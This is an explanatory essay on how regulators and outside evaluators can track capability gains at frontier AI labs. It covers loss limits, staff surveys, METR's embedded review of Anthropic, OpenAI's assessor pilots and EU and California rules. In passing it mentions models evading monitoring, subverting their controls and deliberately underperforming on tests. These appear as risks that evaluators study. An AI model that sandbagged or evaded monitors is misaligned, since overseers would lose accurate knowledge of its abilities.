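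A steep fall in loss is therefore a good reason to expect a stronger model, but a flat curve is weak evidence that capabilities have stalled. OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years during which its models improved enormously.

The other two drawbacks apply mainly to limits. A developer close to a limit has a reason to distort its loss, unlike one that only uses loss to guide its own research. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but might not spot subtler ones without reading the training code and data. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*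 (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train, so capability could jump when the limit was lifted.

Kaplan instead wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and he offers to share data with OpenAI and others. His view is closer to Pachocki's than it appears in their exchange, since Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss does not capture advances beyond pretraining and had also proposed limits based on "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues favour a loss limit despite its faults, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the industry could improve the standard later.

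### Asking the people who use the model

Loss is measured before a model is finished, but a developer can also ask employees who work with the finished model what it can do. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6.

Such a survey has advantages. AI researchers know what a junior colleague's job involves, including parts that no benchmark covers, such as noticing that an experiment answers the wrong question. They try new models, often before release, on problems that nobody has solved. They can compare a model with the one they used a month earlier. A survey takes days, costs little, and can't saturate as long as its answer options leave room at both ends.

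Anthropic's survey made poor use of these advantages. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the company's evidence to go on.

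Sixteen colleagues are also less informative than 16 strangers, because they use the same tools and hear one another's opinions. If the correlation between any two people's errors is r, then n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 16 people and an invented correlation of 0.3, that comes to about three. Surveying 100 of the same colleagues would raise it only slightly, to 3.3. METR's recommendation of a larger sample is therefore worth less than adding people from outside the company with the same access to the model.

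Anthropic's employees also had a conflict of interest. Their employer stood to gain from releasing the model, and an alarming answer could have delayed the release or brought stricter safeguards on their own work. They may still have answered honestly, and they could also have overestimated the model's abilities. The software developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. So an overseer can't correct a staff survey simply by assuming that the risk is higher than the answers suggest.

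A developer could make staff judgement easier to check by asking for numerical forecasts. Researchers might estimate the chance that the model will complete each of 20 planned projects without help. Within months, the developer could compare these estimates with the results to see whose to trust. METR also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that gives earlier warning of progress, and pointed out that AI could substantially accelerate research well before fully automating it.

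Even when a developer's judgement is careful, the public may get a simplified version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

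METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the judgement about the threshold was.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

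METR could compare the two versions because it was working inside the company at the time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of its access as unprecedented. That access included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

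METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the difference might be because earlier Anthropic scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

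Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to defend. Outsiders had lacked some of the most important data points. However, the internal scores also have weaknesses, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

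METR also guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.18 times as fast as before. If the pace rose to 1.4, the figure without AI would be 1.08. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

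The 80% is much weaker evidence than the 1.9, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without its models. Employees' estimates of their own speed are a poor substitute, and a rising share of AI-written code may not mean faster research. Anthropic could get firmer evidence by giving a random half of its smaller research projects an older model for a few months. This would slow the company's progress to some extent, but it would directly measure the effect of a better model. In the interviews, researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but they described "signs of life".

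According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence and covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR's table of what it could and could not discuss at least shows readers where the gaps are. But the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, as METR acknowledged, so another evaluator who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

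Readers therefore have to consider how far they trust METR. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

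### Embedded assessors and their terms

The AI companies now plan to make inside access more regular. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The following month it announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It likened them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

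OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November, the company announced a narrower programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with its own agreed scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their full reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected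 its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that the restrictions may prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

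| | METR at Anthropic, August to October | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | Six weeks | Four months |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up AI research | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Whether models subvert their alignment or controls |
| Publication | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

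Only METR's assessment set out to measure the pace of capability gains. OpenAI describes its programme as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so its assessors could do excellent work without anyone checking whether the next model is a large jump in capability. They may still notice such a jump while working with an unreleased model. Transluce could then report it, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but could not publish the result.

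Interviews and internal messages may matter more for detecting a jump in capability than for checking a particular safeguard. A researcher who has just watched a model solve a problem that took the team a year will probably tell colleagues long before anyone writes a report. An assessor who can speak only to approved employees about an agreed subject could easily miss it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another of OpenAI's principles for assessors is allowing time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw, but it would also delay news of a capability gain.

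Shorter visits can cover more companies. In the spring of 2026 METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, and saw some non-public information on how the companies used them. An overseer probably needs both kinds of access, because a deep study of one company can't show whether another has pulled ahead.

### Figures a company could publish regularly

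Public measurements would reach people who have no inside access to AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also published its own current figures.

The first measure is the most relevant to capability, because a model has to be good at research before a company hands much of it over. But the share of work that AI performs is a poor guide to speed. Suppose AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest as slowly as before. Research then goes

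1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. At a share of 50% it goes twice as fast, at 80% five times and at 90% ten times. In practice the gain is smaller, because AI takes time and people have to check its work. The formula also shows why the last few percentage points matter so much. Going from 90% to 95% would double the speed, though on a chart of AI's share it would look like a minor change.

A company can also change what it counts as AI's work, so these figures need outside checks. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to monitor them. The early record is mixed. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

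None of the three measures tests what a model can do. They would be more informative alongside loss and capability scores for internal models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have now shown they can publish at least some of those scores.

### What the law requires

All the access described so far is voluntary, but California and the EU also impose legal duties on AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply with those rules by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025).

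| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the strictest duties | Those with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Those above 10^26 training operations, from companies with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Capability testing | State-of-the-art tests, with elicitation strong enough to match what people misusing the model could achieve, and usually independent evaluators | The company publishes its own approach to testing for catastrophic risk and has to follow it |
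| Internal models | Lighter tests at set points during development | The company assesses risks from internal use and sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets |
| Reporting on a release | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the release date, with updates at least every six months for the company's most capable models | A public report with summaries of the risk assessments |
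| Confidential material | The AI Office receives a largely unredacted report, while the public gets a summary where necessary | The company can redact trade secrets from public documents, but has to explain why and keep the originals for five years |

The EU's testing rules are much more demanding. They call for the kind of elicitation that can turn a weak result into a useful estimate, and they require companies to consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, which is one of the few forward-looking legal duties.

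SB 53 is stronger than the AI Act on internal use, because its duties don't depend on a model's release. The AI Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, so a company that kept a model purely for its own research might have to tell the AI Office little about what the model could do.

Both rules cover models based on the computation used to train them, which is becoming a poor guide to capability. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If that figure includes all the computation that counts under SB 53, the law's duties for individual frontier models would not apply to them, although Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is more likely to cover such models, but as algorithms improve, developers will need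 less and less computation to reach the same capability.

### The months before release

A hypothetical timetable shows when overseers could learn about a new model. A company finishes pretraining the model in January, starts using it for its own research in March, and releases it in September. The AI Act requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass the threshold, so the Commission may know by January that a large model exists, but it would not know how capable the model is. If the company had assessed the catastrophic risks of using the model internally, California might receive a summary of that assessment in June. The AI Office would receive the company's full report in September.

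From March to September, the company's staff would know far more about the model than any authority would. In those six months, the time horizons of leading models would more than triple at the rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

Neither rule requires a company to report its pretraining loss, its internal models' scores on a common scale, or how much AI is accelerating its research. A California summary could also omit a large gain in mathematics, because SB 53 is concerned with catastrophic risks such as weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code goes somewhat further by listing automating AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider. But the company still writes the report, and the AI Office has to know what to ask to find a result the company left out.

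Companies could fill part of this gap without revealing how they train their models. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of text for measuring the loss of every developer's models. A regulator could keep the text secret and have a trusted assessor measure each new model's loss on it inside the company, correcting for differences in how models split text into tokens. To catch gains from reinforcement learning, the assessor would also need to give the finished model a small set of hard research tasks as soon as the company's staff started using the model.
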